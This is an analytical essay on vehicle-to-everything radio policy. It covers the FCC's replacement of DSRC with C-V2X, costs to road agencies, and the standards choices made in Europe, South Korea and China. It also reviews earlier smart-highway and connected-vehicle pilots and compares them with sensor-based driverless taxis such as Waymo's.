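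Tennessee's figures show how imprecise such estimates are. DOT's *Replacing DSRC Roadside Units With C-V2X Units on a 28-Mile Section* (2025) gives a headline cost of $1.8 million for replacing 125 units along a Nashville motorway, or $14,400 each, but its table gives $950,000, or $7,600 each. DOT's *Connected Vehicle System Deployment Costs are Estimated at $3,000 to $5,000* (2025), a summary covering the same motorway and a test street in Chattanooga, puts upgrades to existing systems at more than $20,000 per location. Even at $20,000 each, $550 million would cover 27,500 locations.

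The FCC kept its own cost figure low partly by excluding some costs. It left out money already spent on research and trials because no decision could recover it. Ignoring that money is right when deciding whether to switch, but it does not settle who should bear the loss. The FCC also left out the cost of changing from DSRC to C-V2X, partly because licensees had already begun the change. Utah rejected this reasoning. It had installed its first C-V2X units in April 2020 to see how they performed, largely because the FCC was considering allowing them, and it still preferred DSRC. The FCC therefore treated agencies' preparations for its decision as evidence that the decision cost them nothing. In 2024 it also reasoned that the delay had lowered the remaining cost because some of the conversion work was already done, but licensees had paid for that work.

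Utah's claim was overstated too. Utah expected the radios to last ten years and had been running the first ones since 2017, so by December 2026 those would have been close to retirement anyway. It acknowledged that a discount for wear would be reasonable but did not apply one.

The sums were small, and the refusal probably did most of its harm by influencing later decisions. Only the agencies that had installed DSRC early, often with DOT's encouragement and grants, had to pay for replacements. That gives agencies good reason to be cautious about adopting C-V2X early.

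### Deployment in 2026

In August 2024, DOT published *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, a national plan with three phases. Leading agencies get systems running by 2028, more agencies join them by 2031, and the network covers the whole country by 2036. DOT set targets for roadside equipment, vehicles and spectrum in each phase but called them aspirational. The targets imply neither a mandate nor dedicated federal money, although about $200 million in grant-funded projects was under way.

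DOT's safety case for the C-V2X plan depends on NHTSA's estimate of how many lives two warning functions would save. NHTSA made that estimate for DSRC, the older radio, and for a year in which every car has a radio because the law requires one. The C-V2X plan includes no such requirement, and even with radios in half of all cars, most of those lives would not be saved.

The largest current project is a $60 million federal accelerator with sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. Each site must demonstrate that its system works safely and as designed before it can receive the next phase of funding. According to DOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*, the Texas team held its demonstration on 14 July 2026 and Utah's on 11 and 12 August, with Arizona's due later in the year. Both teams showed signals that give priority to emergency vehicles, warnings to drivers about to run a red light,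 and protection for pedestrians. The Texas test took place during a storm so heavy that drivers could barely see the signals, but the radio warnings still arrived.

These demonstrations avoided much of the problem that defeated DSRC in cars. A red-light warning needs a radio in one car and one at the signal. If 10% of cars and 80% of signals have radios, the warning is available 8% of the time a car approaches a signal, whereas only 1% of encounters between two cars involve two radios. An agency that owns both the buses and the signals can do better still by equipping both, as Utah had already done with its snow ploughs. DOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024) reports that crash rates fell by up to about twice as much on the equipped routes as on the others, but this is weak evidence about safety because it compares only two winters. The same briefing reports that school buses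 in Alpharetta, Georgia, made 40% fewer stops once signals gave them priority. Georgia has since become one of the larger adopters. METRO Magazine counted more than 700 sites there ready for C-V2X, in addition to over 1,200 signals with connected technology.

Adoption still lags in private cars. Cars with factory-installed radios took part in the Texas and Utah demonstrations, and DOT presented this as proof that roadside units can work with more than add-on devices. DOT named no models and gave no sales figures. Such cars are probably still uncommon, since DOT thought it worth announcing that one could communicate with a traffic signal. The FCC had given little weight to the carmakers' 2020 promise of five million radios, partly because it could not enforce the promise, and nothing has replaced it.

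### Did the FCC repeat its mistake?

Commissioner O'Rielly regretted in 2020 that the FCC was again naming a technology, but the new rules are at least looser than the old ones, which required DSRC units to comply with a particular engineering standard from 2010. In 2024 the FCC defined C-V2X only as "the use of cellular radio techniques" to exchange data on the road, and let licensees use any of three 10-megahertz channels or combine them. It also dropped the old rules on the zone each roadside unit may cover, because DSRC had been so little used, according to Venable's *FCC Adopts Final Rules on C-V2X in 5.9 GHz for Auto Safety* (2024). An agency can therefore improve its equipment without asking for a new rule.

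Even under loose rules, two generations of radio can be incompatible. The C-V2X that agencies are installing comes from the 4G phone standard. NHTSA reported that the 5G version cannot exchange messages with it, cannot share the 30 megahertz with it, and has no spectrum of its own. The mobile industry finished its first 5G version in mid-2020, a few months before the FCC voted, so the 4G radio already had a successor when the FCC chose it. By contrast, the engineers behind DSRC designed its successor, 802.11bd, to exchange basic messages with older units. The FCC gave up that upgrade path when it left the DSRC family.

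The designers of 5G vehicle radio intended it to supplement the 4G version. It would handle more demanding uses, such as cars sharing what their sensors detect or agreeing on who merges first, while 4G units went on sending basic warnings. Defenders of the choice can therefore argue that a 4G unit bought today will stay useful. But running both versions needs spectrum for both. 5GAA and the carmakers asked for another 40 megahertz, and the FCC declined, telling the industry to find the limits of the 30 it had. Unless that changes, the 5G version can enter the vehicle band only by displacing the 4G one.

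The FCC had little choice but to name a radio in 2020, because two incompatible systems in 30 megahertz would have wasted much of the spectrum and carmakers were waiting for a decision. Its more serious mistakes were in how it carried out that decision. It announced the end of DSRC four years before it had rules for the replacement, which gave agencies and carmakers a reason to buy neither. Switching between two radios that perform about equally well also did nothing about the main obstacle, which was that carmakers had no reason to install one.

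Because adoption has been slow, the FCC could for now still change radios again if the 5G version proves clearly better. Road agencies would again bear the main cost. Once carmakers have sold millions of cars with 4G radios, a change would require the FCC to find more spectrum, ask carmakers to fit both kinds of radio, or cut off drivers who had paid for the warnings.

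## How Europe, South Korea and China chose a vehicle radio standard

Europe, South Korea and China had to choose between the same two radios as the FCC, one derived from Wi-Fi and the other cellular. In 2019 the European Commission tried to write the Wi-Fi-derived radio into EU law, but the member states blocked the attempt. South Korea's government paid for trials of both and picked the cellular radio in December 2023. China backed the cellular radio early, and its carmakers were announcing models with it by 2019.

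### The Commission tries to settle the question

In Europe DSRC is called ITS-G5. In 2011 the carmakers of the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium said they would start fitting connected-car systems on a large scale by 2015, but they missed that date. The Commission concluded that large-scale deployment required carmakers, suppliers and road authorities to follow a common approach. It brought them together in 2014, and sixteen member states went on to test roadside messages jointly through a platform called C-Roads, so that roadworks warnings in one country would work in cars from another. By 2019 that work had cost €199 million, of which the EU paid €107 million. In 2016 the mobile-phone and car companies behind C-V2X formed 5GAA, and Europe then had two rival short-range radios.

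The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.3.2019 supplementing Directive 2010/40/EU* (2019) would not have required anyone to install equipment, but anyone who did would have had to follow common specifications. Urgent messages would travel by ITS-G5, which the Commission described as mature, tested and already deployed. Less urgent ones could use the existing 3G and 4G phone networks. Under a review clause, the Commission promised to consider LTE-V2X, the 4G version of C-V2X, and later 5G.

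The Commission expected the rules to bring €78.9 billion of benefits between 2020 and 2035, mostly from fewer crashes, lower fuel bills and shorter journeys, at a cost of €19.1 billion. Requiring radios in all new vehicles would have raised the benefits to €128.9 billion and the cost to €32.3 billion. The mandate would have added €50 billion of benefits for €13.2 billion, almost as good a return as the specifications alone. The Commission wanted to standardise first and consider a mandate later, whereas NHTSA had proposed to do both at once. About 90% of the cost was for equipping vehicles, so even the lower forecast depended on carmakers fitting radios voluntarily.

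### Volkswagen against the mobile industry

Volkswagen, Renault and Toyota supported the rules. Volkswagen mainly argued that engineers had developed and validated the Wi-Fi standard specifically for cars, according to IT Pro's *EU Commission's connected car plans rejected by member states*. The EU's transport commissioner, Violeta Bulc, thought the standard was the quickest way to get connected cars onto the road. In *Support to the EC's Delegated Regulation setting the framework for C-ITS deployment* (2019), the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, a carmakers' group, cited the simTD research project, which found that shared warnings could cut collisions at intersections by more than 50%. That is a good reason to have one common system, but it doesn't favour either radio.

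BMW, Daimler and Ford took the other side, along with Qualcomm, Huawei, Ericsson and Deutsche Telekom. Their case is clearest in an open letter from four industry associations, GSMA's *Europe should avoid a false start on C-ITS* (2019). The associations argued that the review clause was nearly worthless, because any new radio would have to work with devices already using the Wi-Fi standard. Since the two radios can't decode each other's messages, a carmaker that preferred C-V2X would probably have had to fit both. The associations also said that C-V2X could be built into smartphones to protect pedestrians and cyclists, that it offered a path to 5G, and that Europe risked cutting its carmakers off from China and the United States.

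The complaint about the review clause was accurate, but the purpose of the regulation was compatibility, and the associations wanted the Commission to support both radios. If every car had a radio and the two designs split the market evenly, two cars meeting at random would share a design only half the time. The rest of the time, they would be as unprotected as if neither had a radio.

The promise about pedestrians has been slow to materialise. 5GAA has shown pedestrian warnings working in city pilots since 2020, but according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) it was still identifying the barriers to a commercial service and working out what each party would gain. The 5G radio also reached European cars later than the letter's tone suggested. 5GAA first demonstrated direct 5G messages in Audi and BMW vehicles in October 2024, according to its *Berlin Technology Demonstrations Highlight Life-Saving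 Potential of Latest Cellular Vehicle-to-Everything Tech* (2024).

### The member states block the rules

The Commission had issued the rules as a delegated regulation, a detailed measure that an earlier EU law allowed it to write. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, can veto such a measure but cannot amend it. Parliament's transport committee recommended a veto, partly because it thought the rules were not technologically neutral, but on 17 April 2019 the full Parliament declined to veto them.

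Three governments then asked for more time and a written legal opinion. In the Council of the European Union's *Joint comments by Bulgaria, Denmark and Spain* (2019), they complained that the Commission had adopted its impact assessment on the same day as the rules, although the law required the assessment first. They also said it had refused to show a national expert the draft assessment, had forbidden experts to photograph the text on the meeting-room screen, and had given itself emergency powers that the parent law did not allow. On neutrality, they asked whether choosing one technology over another was so important that only the EU's legislators could do it.

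The Council extended the deadline by two months. On 4 July, 21 of the 28 member states opposed the rules, and on 8 July the Council formally objected (Agence Europe, *EU Council confirms objection to delegated act*, 2019). The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) wrongly states that both the Parliament and the Council objected. The procedural record in Parltrack's *Deployment and operational use of cooperative intelligent transport systems* lists only the Council's objection.

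Most of the 21 governments that opposed the European Commission's Wi-Fi plan cited technology neutrality, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *EU Council Rejects European Commission's Wi-Fi Plans For Connected And Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). Germany, France and Italy, all with large car industries, were among them. German carmakers were divided, and the Council's lawyers had also raised doubts, so some governments may have cited neutrality to justify a vote they would have cast anyway.

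### What Europe has deployed since

After the veto, both radios were legal and carmakers did not have to install either. Volkswagen went ahead with ITS-G5, which it sells as Car2X. It has built about 2.3 million cars with the radio for Europe, according to Neacsu's *Car2X vehicle-to-everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe*. In April 2026 Toyota engineer Juan Alamo put the European total for all makes at 2.5 million, Traffic Technology Today reported. If both figures are right, about nine in ten of these cars are Volkswagens.

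That is a hundred times as many as General Motors said it had built in the United States. But the EU has more than 250 million cars, so at most about 1% have the radio, and two cars meeting at random could warn each other in about one encounter in 10,000. The odds are better where Volkswagens are common, but worse if owners leave the system off, since the main user has to switch it on in the car's menu. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* lists it as standard only on the ID.7, an electric saloon, and as an option on eight other models, including the Golf.

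Volkswagen's customers benefit from the radio even before other drivers buy one, because road operators have equipped the places where a warning is most useful. Germany's motorway company has put transmitters on more than 1,000 roadworks trailers, and Austria has roadside units throughout its motorway network. With Volkswagen's assisted-driving system on, the car can slow down for the end of a traffic jam before its own sensors can detect it. American agencies found the same advantage in equipping traffic signals and their own vehicles.

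The European Commission's *Analysis of the Member States' 2025 ITS reports* (2026) counts about 5,900 roadside units across the EU, of which 3,900 are on the main trans-European road network. Alamo's figure was about 3,000, but he may have counted differently. The Commission says that connected services cover 32,700 kilometres of the main network, 12,000 of them through the phone network alone. That leaves 20,700 kilometres for 3,900 units, or one unit every 5.3 kilometres. Volkswagen gives the radio's range as up to 800 metres, so most drivers on these roads probably pass through patches of signal with long gaps between them, which is enough for a warning about roadworks several kilometres ahead.

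Between 2014 and 2025 the EU contributed more than €850 million of the €1.9 billion invested in road technology of this kind. Those sums cover traffic information and emergency-call systems as well as vehicle radio, so the amount spent on vehicle radio is much smaller.

The Commission has not yet replaced the blocked rules. It held a first workshop on new specifications in June 2025 and planned to launch a supporting study in 2026. In September 2025 C-Roads and the carmakers' consortium published a common technical profile for roadside services, starting with ITS-G5. Europe therefore has a voluntary agreement close to the 2019 specification for the equipment already on its roads, and carmakers can still use C-V2X instead.

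### South Korea tests both radios

In South Korea the dispute was between two ministries. The land and transport ministry had spent years on WAVE, the Korean name for DSRC. *내년 `커넥티드 카` 3000대 일반도로 달린다*, by the journalist Song, reports that it had planned a pilot with 3,000 cars around Sejong and Daejeon. In 2021 a team funded by the ministry used WAVE to drive four lorries in convoy along about 80 kilometres of motorway, 12.5 metres apart and at 80 to 90 kilometres an hour. *C-V2X 기반 커넥티드 차량을 위한 유즈케이스 분석 및 서비스 기술 개발 동향* (Song, 2024), a review by an engineer at a state research institute, describes the convoy and the later move of Korean research to C-V2X.

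The science ministry wanted LTE-V2X, as did the phone and car industries. The two ministries had been arguing since 2019, and neither the finance ministry nor the president's office could resolve the dispute. In 2021 they agreed to test both radios. Choi and Cha reported in *Single Standardization Only After 2024* that the plan was to demonstrate LTE-V2X in 2022, run both systems on motorways in 2023 and then adopt a single standard. The government budgeted 12.6 billion won, about $10 million, for the 2022 trials, according to Asia Economy.

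Testing two incompatible radios side by side takes a lot of spectrum. Lim reports in *Government Takes First Step in Demonstration Project* that South Korea's science ministry divided the 70 megahertz available in March 2022. LTE-V2X received the lowest 20 megahertz and WAVE the highest 30. The 20 in between kept the two signals apart and left room for work on 5G radios. More than a quarter of the band served mainly as a gap. An American regulator with only 30 megahertz for vehicles could not have spared that much.

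In September 2023 about 150 experts at a public hearing proposed C-V2X, and on 12 December the two ministries chose LTE-V2X alone. Their stated reasons were mainly commercial. ZDNet's *South Korea chooses C-V2X to build next-generation road safety system* reports that the science ministry hoped a single standard would encourage investment and expected Korean companies to sell equipment in the United States, China and India. In 5GAA's *The Republic of Korea Picks C-V2X as its Technology of Choice* (2023), the cellular industry attributed the choice to "intensive testing" and an analysis of global trends.

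In January 2025 South Korea's state auditor found that the country had no standards or methods for measuring how vehicle radios perform when channels are crowded or an obstacle blocks the line of sight, according to Asia Economy. American tests had found the radios' limits in those conditions, which are also where a warning matters most. Korea apparently chose between the radios without an agreed way to measure their performance in such conditions.

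The Korean study *A Comparison of Delay Time of Traffic Signal Status Information* (Kho, 2022) compared sending a traffic signal's status to a car by WAVE with sending it over the ordinary LTE phone network. The messages arrived sooner on average over the phone network, although they took a less direct route. This suggests that a city may not need roadside radios to tell drivers when a light will change, but it does not show that direct LTE-V2X messages between cars are faster than WAVE.

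After the decision, South Korea's National Radio Research Agency (2024) published a draft amendment that would delete WAVE from the technical rules so that nobody would think the two standards could still coexist. That left the land ministry's pilots and lorry research without a standard to build on. Small companies that had developed WAVE products for the pilots, then stopped to wait while the ministries argued, probably lost the most. Hyundai had protected itself by working on 5G vehicle radio while keeping its systems compatible with DSRC.

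The state auditor also noted that the government had meant to decide by 2021, so the dispute delayed the decision by about two years. The country still had incompatible systems after that. In 2025 the science ministry awarded 4.5 billion won for a project in Daejeon on keeping cars connected across different V2X systems, according to Asia Economy's *Daejeon City and ETRI Launch Demonstration of Cooperative Communication Technology*.

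### China commits early

China chose C-V2X without putting its carmakers through a comparable contest. At the Shanghai motor show in April 2019, 14 of them, including SAIC, BYD and Geely, announced that they would introduce C-V2X from as early as 2021. By early 2022 the government had designated it as the national standard, and Xpeng, Great Wall and FAW's Hongqi brand were selling cars with it, according to Choi and Cha. Chinese carmakers planned to fit it in half of all new cars by 2025 and in all of them by about 2030.

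China has also tied the radio to a larger project, which officials and industry call vehicle-road-cloud integration. Roadside cameras and other sensors monitor traffic, computers nearby or in a data centre combine the data, and the system sends the results to cars by radio or phone network. A car can then learn about a pedestrian that no car has detected. This removes part of the coordination problem, because a car can benefit even if no other car is equipped, but the government has to build and maintain much more than roadside radios. It also has to bet that cars will rely on the road for some of their perception. If cars could do all of this with their own sensors, much of the equipment would be of little use.

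The carmakers' targets are weak evidence of deployment in China, since carmakers in Europe and the United States have also announced plans they did not carry out. In 2025, 5GAA still described China as advancing towards "larger-scale deployment", and reported that the country's crash-test rating programme was exploring the use of C-V2X warnings in 2027. Rating points would give carmakers a reason to fit the radio, and the programme would have less need to offer that incentive if half of all new cars already had one.

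### Speed, losses and cars

China settled on a radio first. South Korea took about four years from the start of the ministries' talks, and Europe still had no binding choice in April 2026, almost seven years after the veto. The order is different for equipped cars on the road, of which Europe has a documented fleet of about 2.5 million. The Chinese market exceeds 20 million cars a year, so if Chinese carmakers had met their 2025 target, they would have equipped more cars that year than Europe has in total. However, the target doesn't show how many cars they actually equipped, so it can't be compared with Europe's count. South Korea's decision is too recent to have changed its car fleet much.

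South Korea lost money when it abandoned WAVE, but it had not yet deployed the technology nationwide. The $10 million budgeted for trials in 2022 would have paid for fewer than seven conversions the size of Utah's, so on those figures a trial is cheap compared with replacing a national network. It is harder to say what the government learned from this one. By 2023 the United States had dropped DSRC and China had chosen C-V2X, and a country that exports cars and electronics had good reason to follow them whatever its own tests showed. The government might have made the same decision after two more years of waiting without any trials, although the trials may have helped the land ministry accept it.

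Almost all the radios that Volkswagen and the road operators installed in Europe are still usable, because no regulator has outlawed them. That could change if the Commission's next rules favour C-V2X, and the potential loss grows as more cars are sold with Car2X.

These differences do not show which method of choosing is best. China's market is large enough for suppliers to build whatever it specifies, and its government was also promoting Chinese makers of mobile equipment such as Huawei. South Korea could watch larger countries choose first. Europe had one carmaker big enough to create much of a network by itself, which may explain its fleet of radio-equipped cars better than any EU decision does.

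### Neutrality in practice

The Council's veto is the closest there is to a test of technology neutrality for vehicle radio. Supporters can point out that Volkswagen put ITS-G5 on the road without a law requiring it, and that no European public agency has had to remove equipment, as American agencies have. The mobile industry's fear that Europe would shut out C-V2X also did not come true. But neutrality did not produce the competition between radios that its supporters wanted. According to Traffic Technology Today, Ralf Weber of Qualcomm, which sells C-V2X chips, said in April 2026 that without a real business case "no one is interested".

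The Commission's rules might not have done much better. They would have specified which radio to fit without giving carmakers a reason to fit one. They would mainly have removed the risk of choosing the wrong radio, and Volkswagen's rivals might then have followed it. It is hard to say how many, since Renault and Toyota already favoured ITS-G5 and still account for few of the equipped cars.

Neutrality works better for messages that can wait a few seconds. A warning of ice or a closed lane can reach a car through any phone network and any company's software, which is how the Commission's 12,000 kilometres of phone-only coverage works. A government can therefore stay neutral about roadworks warnings but may still have to choose a standard for crash warnings between cars.

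Since 2018 Europe has also required new car models to include eCall, which phones the emergency number 112 after a crash. Weber complained that the technology had been ready in 2008 and was out of date by the time the law took effect. The first systems use voice channels on 2G and 3G networks, which phone companies are now closing. A Commission study cited by 5GAA estimates that the closures could affect up to 66.8 million vehicles. Both Weber and 5GAA speak for the cellular industry, whose network closures are causing the problem.

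Even so, the mandate put eCall into more than 25 times as many vehicles as have Car2X, partly because eCall doesn't depend on other cars being equipped. It needs only an emergency centre that can answer, and EU law required member states to provide those. Weber proposes a clause requiring the "state of the art", so that the technology can change without a new law. That would suit eCall, because an emergency centre can support old and new calls at once. But for crash warnings between cars, a new radio would still have to exchange messages with the old ones, a condition the mobile industry objected to in 2019.

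## Smart-highway pilots and the cars that did not need them

Engineers have debated how much an automated car needs from the road since before the disputes over which vehicle-radio equipment to put beside it. In August 1997 the public could see two approaches on the same stretch of Interstate 15 near San Diego, where some cars steered by magnets buried in the lane and others by camera.

Congress had ordered the demonstration in a 1991 transport act, which set 1997 as the target for a first automated road or test track. DOT went further and, according to the Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), created a consortium of nine organisations, led by General Motors, with seven years to choose one preferred design for automated highways across the country. DOT planned to contribute about $20 million a year, or some $140 million in all, but federal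 funding fell short of that plan in two of the first three years. The FHWA, the federal highway agency, described the programme as its largest single research project.

The main attraction of smart highways was capacity. A lane of human drivers carries about 2,000 cars an hour, or one every 50 metres on average at 100 kilometres an hour. Automated cars could drive much closer together, adding capacity without new lanes, which could cost $100 million a mile in a congested city.

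### Steering by magnet and steering by camera

Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau (1997), in *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration*, describe the two largest demonstrations, one by their own team at Carnegie Mellon University and the other by a team at Berkeley. The Berkeley team placed magnets along the middle of the lane, one every 1.4 metres. Sensors under each car's bumpers measured its distance from the line of magnets, and a computer corrected the steering. The engineers could also tell cars about a curve ahead with a simple binary code, made by placing some magnets with the north pole up and others with the south pole up.

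Eight Buicks drove over the magnets in a platoon, 6.5 metres apart, while the lead car sent its speed and other data to the rest by radio 50 times a second. Such short gaps can be safer than they look. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed with a gap d between them, and the front one suddenly brakes harder than the one behind by an amount a. If nothing else changes, they collide at a relative speed of

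v = √(2ad)

With a = 5 metres per second squared, the relative speed at impact is about 3 metres per second for a gap of 1 metre, 8 for the Buicks' gap and 14 for a gap of 20 metres. At much longer distances the second car has time to respond. The consortium's simulations were consistent with this: cars in platoons collided more often than automated cars that kept their distance, but had fewer high-speed collisions.

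No human can react in time at these distances, so the Berkeley design locked the driver out of the controls until the car had left the platoon. It also depended on keeping out obstacles and ordinary cars, which meant barriers and probably a lane reserved for automated cars.

Carnegie Mellon's team wanted cars that could join ordinary traffic one at a time. It equipped two saloons, a minivan and two city buses with a camera behind the windscreen. The software converted each image into a view from above and searched for the curve that best matched the visible edges. These could be raised dots, joints in the pavement or the edge of the hard shoulder, so the road needed no new equipment. Radar kept the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the driver could take over at any time, as with cruise control.

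The team used radio to supplement the cars' sensors. When the first car's sensors found a barrel in the lane, it radioed the vehicles behind, and they changed lanes before their own sensors had detected the barrel. Traffic was simulated at one point and the lane changes were arranged to be easy, so the test showed that the parts could work together but gave little evidence of how safe they would be on an ordinary day.

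The consortium's computer models clearly favoured the design that needed more from the road.

| Design | What the road must provide | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | Nothing new | 2,200 |
| Automated cars in ordinary traffic | Nothing new | Little gain |
| Automated cars in their own lane | Separate lane and ramps | 1,500–5,000 |
| Automated platoons in their own lane | Separate lane and ramps | 2,300–11,000 |

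The models left out lorries and any entrances and exits along the way, where long platoons cause the most trouble because they block merging cars. They still correctly showed that the design states could adopt without building anything would hardly reduce congestion, while the one that would reduce it needed its own lane.

Dick Bishop, who managed the programme at the FHWA, estimated that equipping a mile of road for the second design would cost under $10,000, compared with $1 million to $100 million to build a new mile, Government Technology reported. His estimate did not include separate lanes for automated cars, which the consortium expected to cost about as much as car-pool lanes.

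Converting an existing lane would save the construction cost but create a coordination problem. If a state reserved one lane in four for automated cars when only 1% of cars could use it, the other 99% of drivers would lose a quarter of the road. If it waited until more people had such cars, few people would have a reason to buy one.

Equipment built into a road also has to last as long as the road and be positioned as accurately as the vehicles need to steer. At a pavement test track in Nevada, driverless lorries followed a buried cable for more than 800,000 kilometres. Where the crew had laid the cable slightly out of line, the lorries swayed at the same point on every lap until they wore grooves in the asphalt, and the operators had to repave that section and replace the cable. Passing lorries also gradually shifted the cable along its conduit until it snapped. The system worked well for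 a few well-maintained vehicles on one track, but Thorpe and colleagues doubted that it would suit mass use.

### A decision made before the demonstration

DOT began to doubt the programme in late 1996, while the consortium was still planning the demonstration. In the spring of 1997 it told the consortium that it wanted to concentrate on technology that could reach drivers sooner, such as collision warnings. The cars ran on Interstate 15 in August, and DOT withdrew its funding in December. The expiry of the transport act that had paid for the research hastened the decision, which did not depend on what engineers learned from the demonstration.

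DOT had asked the Transportation Research Board, part of the National Research Council, for an independent review. The review committee agreed with ending the programme. It thought that nobody could have settled a national design in seven years, and that DOT had given the consortium two conflicting jobs, evaluating automated highways and promoting them. For example, the consortium reported that land-use experts at a workshop expected automated highways to have minimal impact, but the committee found no such conclusion in the workshop's draft report. The consortium also found that the mixed-traffic design offered little, but kept it on its list because state officials disliked the cost of separate lanes.

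The demonstration used about 15% of the consortium's spending over three years, when money was short. The committee judged that the demonstration was meant to "display, rather than assess". But preparing for it had involved thousands of miles of automated driving, with several technologies on the same road, and the committee urged DOT to commission an independent study of what had happened.

Choosing a design early would probably have been a mistake. In 1993 and 1994, before it formed the consortium, DOT paid research teams to examine the options. They concluded that magnetic markers or overhead wires were the most promising ways to steer, and that systems built into the road might be the most cost-effective. They also expected full automation to develop gradually out of collision warnings and emergency controls. Their forecast of gradual automation was much better than their conclusions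 about road equipment. A government that acted on those conclusions would have put magnets under its motorways just as cameras and the computers that interpret their images were starting to improve quickly.

In *An Overview of Automated Highway Systems (AHS)* (2003), Sanghyun Cheon argued that stopping work on automated highways had a drawback, because the short-term research that followed was making great advances in vehicle controls but paid little attention to larger questions such as finance, public acceptance and how to get from one system to the next. Those questions became less urgent for steering once cars could steer themselves, but they remained open for vehicle radio, the subject of the federal government's next large road trials.

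### New York, Tampa and Wyoming

In September 2015 DOT chose three sites to use DSRC in everyday traffic, under agreements worth more than $45 million in total, according to an archived version of DOT's *ITS Deployment* page. These pilots followed a trial with 3,000 vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan. New York City concentrated on dense traffic, including warnings between vehicles and help for pedestrians at crossings. Tampa's expressway authority recruited commuters, whose cars could warn of hazards such as a driver entering a reversible lane the wrong way. Wyoming sent warnings about storms and crashes to lorries, snowploughs and patrol cars on Interstate 80.

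New York had planned to equip up to 8,000 vehicles, most of them taxis, but ended with about 3,000, mainly from the city's own fleets. Tampa had planned for 1,600 private cars and equipped approximately 1,000 cars, seven buses and eight trolleys, according to DOT's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2024).

*Advancing Interoperable Connectivity Deployment* (Hartman, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2023), the programme's summary of results, lists the reasons for such difficulties. The equipment was immature, suppliers were few, the pandemic disrupted operations, and ride-hailing companies changed the taxi business while New York was preparing its pilot. The FCC also voted in November 2020 to abolish the radio technology that all three sites were using. The summary acknowledges that these limits reduced the effects of many applications, but still counts it as a success that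 the three sites overcame their technical problems, met goals for compatibility and security, and showed that agencies could run several large systems on common standards.

That is a reasonable claim about engineering. Each site had to pass one review before it could move from planning to building, and another before it could begin operating. DOT designed these reviews to manage the risk that a site would fail to deliver. It thought competition would discourage the sites from sharing what they learned, so any site that met the terms could continue, regardless of how the others performed. DOT could therefore use the reviews to stop a city that had built its system badly, but not one that had built a good system hardly anybody needed.

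### What the pilots could measure

DOT's Volpe Center, which did not run any of the sites, assessed safety. DOT's *Connected Vehicle Pilot (CVP) Deployment Program* page explains that all three sites supplied data to a secure federal store so that outside researchers could use it. The evaluators were therefore much more independent than the 1997 consortium, but they had a different problem because crashes are rare.

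The United States had 5.6 million police-reported crashes in 2012. If each involved two vehicles, a fleet of 1,000 cars can expect roughly 40 crashes a year, and chance will typically change that number by about six. A device that prevented a fifth of all crashes would prevent eight of them, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a lucky year. A fleet of this size is far too small to show an effect on deaths, since 1,000 average cars are involved in about one death every eight years.

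Warnings between cars are far harder to evaluate, because both cars need radios. Suppose a million cars use a region's roads and 1,000 have radios. Only one in a thousand of the cars an equipped car meets will also be equipped. NHTSA estimates that radios in every car would prevent 13% to 18% of crashes. If the 1,000 equipped cars have 40 crashes a year, their radios would prevent about one crash every 160 years. Tampa's commuters used the same expressway at the same times of day, so they met more often than this. Even if they met twenty times as often, the pilot would have had to run for about eight years to prevent one crash.

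The sites therefore had to measure events that happen more often. In the last phase of Tampa's pilot, which included carmakers, the system recorded 150,000 interactions with equipped vehicles and issued over 22,000 warnings, according to Automotive Fleet's *Tampa Pilot Project Proves Safety Value of Connected Vehicle Technologies*. That headline overstates the evidence, because the number of warnings shows that the radios were working but not how many warnings were false, how many drivers had already seen the danger, or how many braked because of the message.

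New York tested a phone app that helps pedestrians at crossings. DOT's *NYC Connected Vehicle Pilot Found That 83 Percent of Participants Felt Safer* (2022) gives the main result in its title. That is useful to know, but people can feel safer without being safer, and a pedestrian who trusts an app too much may take less care.

Evaluators can do better by measuring behaviour that often comes before a crash, such as hard braking, speeding into a bend or running a red light, because it is common enough to compare across a few hundred vehicles. The most reliable design equips every vehicle but silences the warnings in a randomly chosen half, so that the evaluator can compare similar drivers with and without them. The conclusion still depends on how well changes in this behaviour predict changes in crashes.

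### Cars that rely on their own sensors

While the three sites were equipping fleets, companies were putting the other 1997 design, Carnegie Mellon's, on the road with better sensors, far more computing and no driver to take over. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities, and Baidu's Apollo Go has done the same in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. Waymo's cars navigate with cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps that the company makes itself, and its software has learned much of its driving from recorded examples. A city does not have to install anything before the service starts.

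The companies' advantage in evidence is almost as important as their advantage in deployment. Every mile a driverless taxi covers tests the whole system, whatever equipment other cars have. Waymo's cars had covered 100 million miles without a driver by the middle of 2025. At the 2012 crash rate, calculated using the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive a year, human drivers would have had some 370 police-reported crashes over the same 100 million miles. Chance would typically move that number by about 19, so a fleet that had a fifth fewer crashes would stand out clearly.

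Waymo reported a much larger difference, with roughly 90% fewer serious-injury crashes up to June 2025 than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The company did the comparison itself, and any such result depends on the human benchmark, since city streets have more crashes per mile than the national average and drivers don't report every minor collision. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap of that size. They matter more for deaths, because there are only about 1.1 per 100 million miles of human driving, and a fleet must drive many times that distance to show a difference.

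When a parked van or a hill blocks its sensors' view, a driverless car can slow down, as a careful human driver does. This takes some time but needs no help from anyone else. Cars in a fleet can also share what one of them has seen, such as a closed road, over an ordinary phone network. Roadside radio would help most where slowing down causes long delays or a hazard appears very late, for instance when another driver is about to run a red light. Roadside data could still help driverless taxis, but Waymo's service does not depend on it.

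Self-reliant cars still depend on public infrastructure. When a power cut darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo suspended its service after some of its cars stopped in the street. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm the situation, and the outage was so large that it produced too many requests at once. Battery backup at traffic signals would have helped these cars and other drivers.

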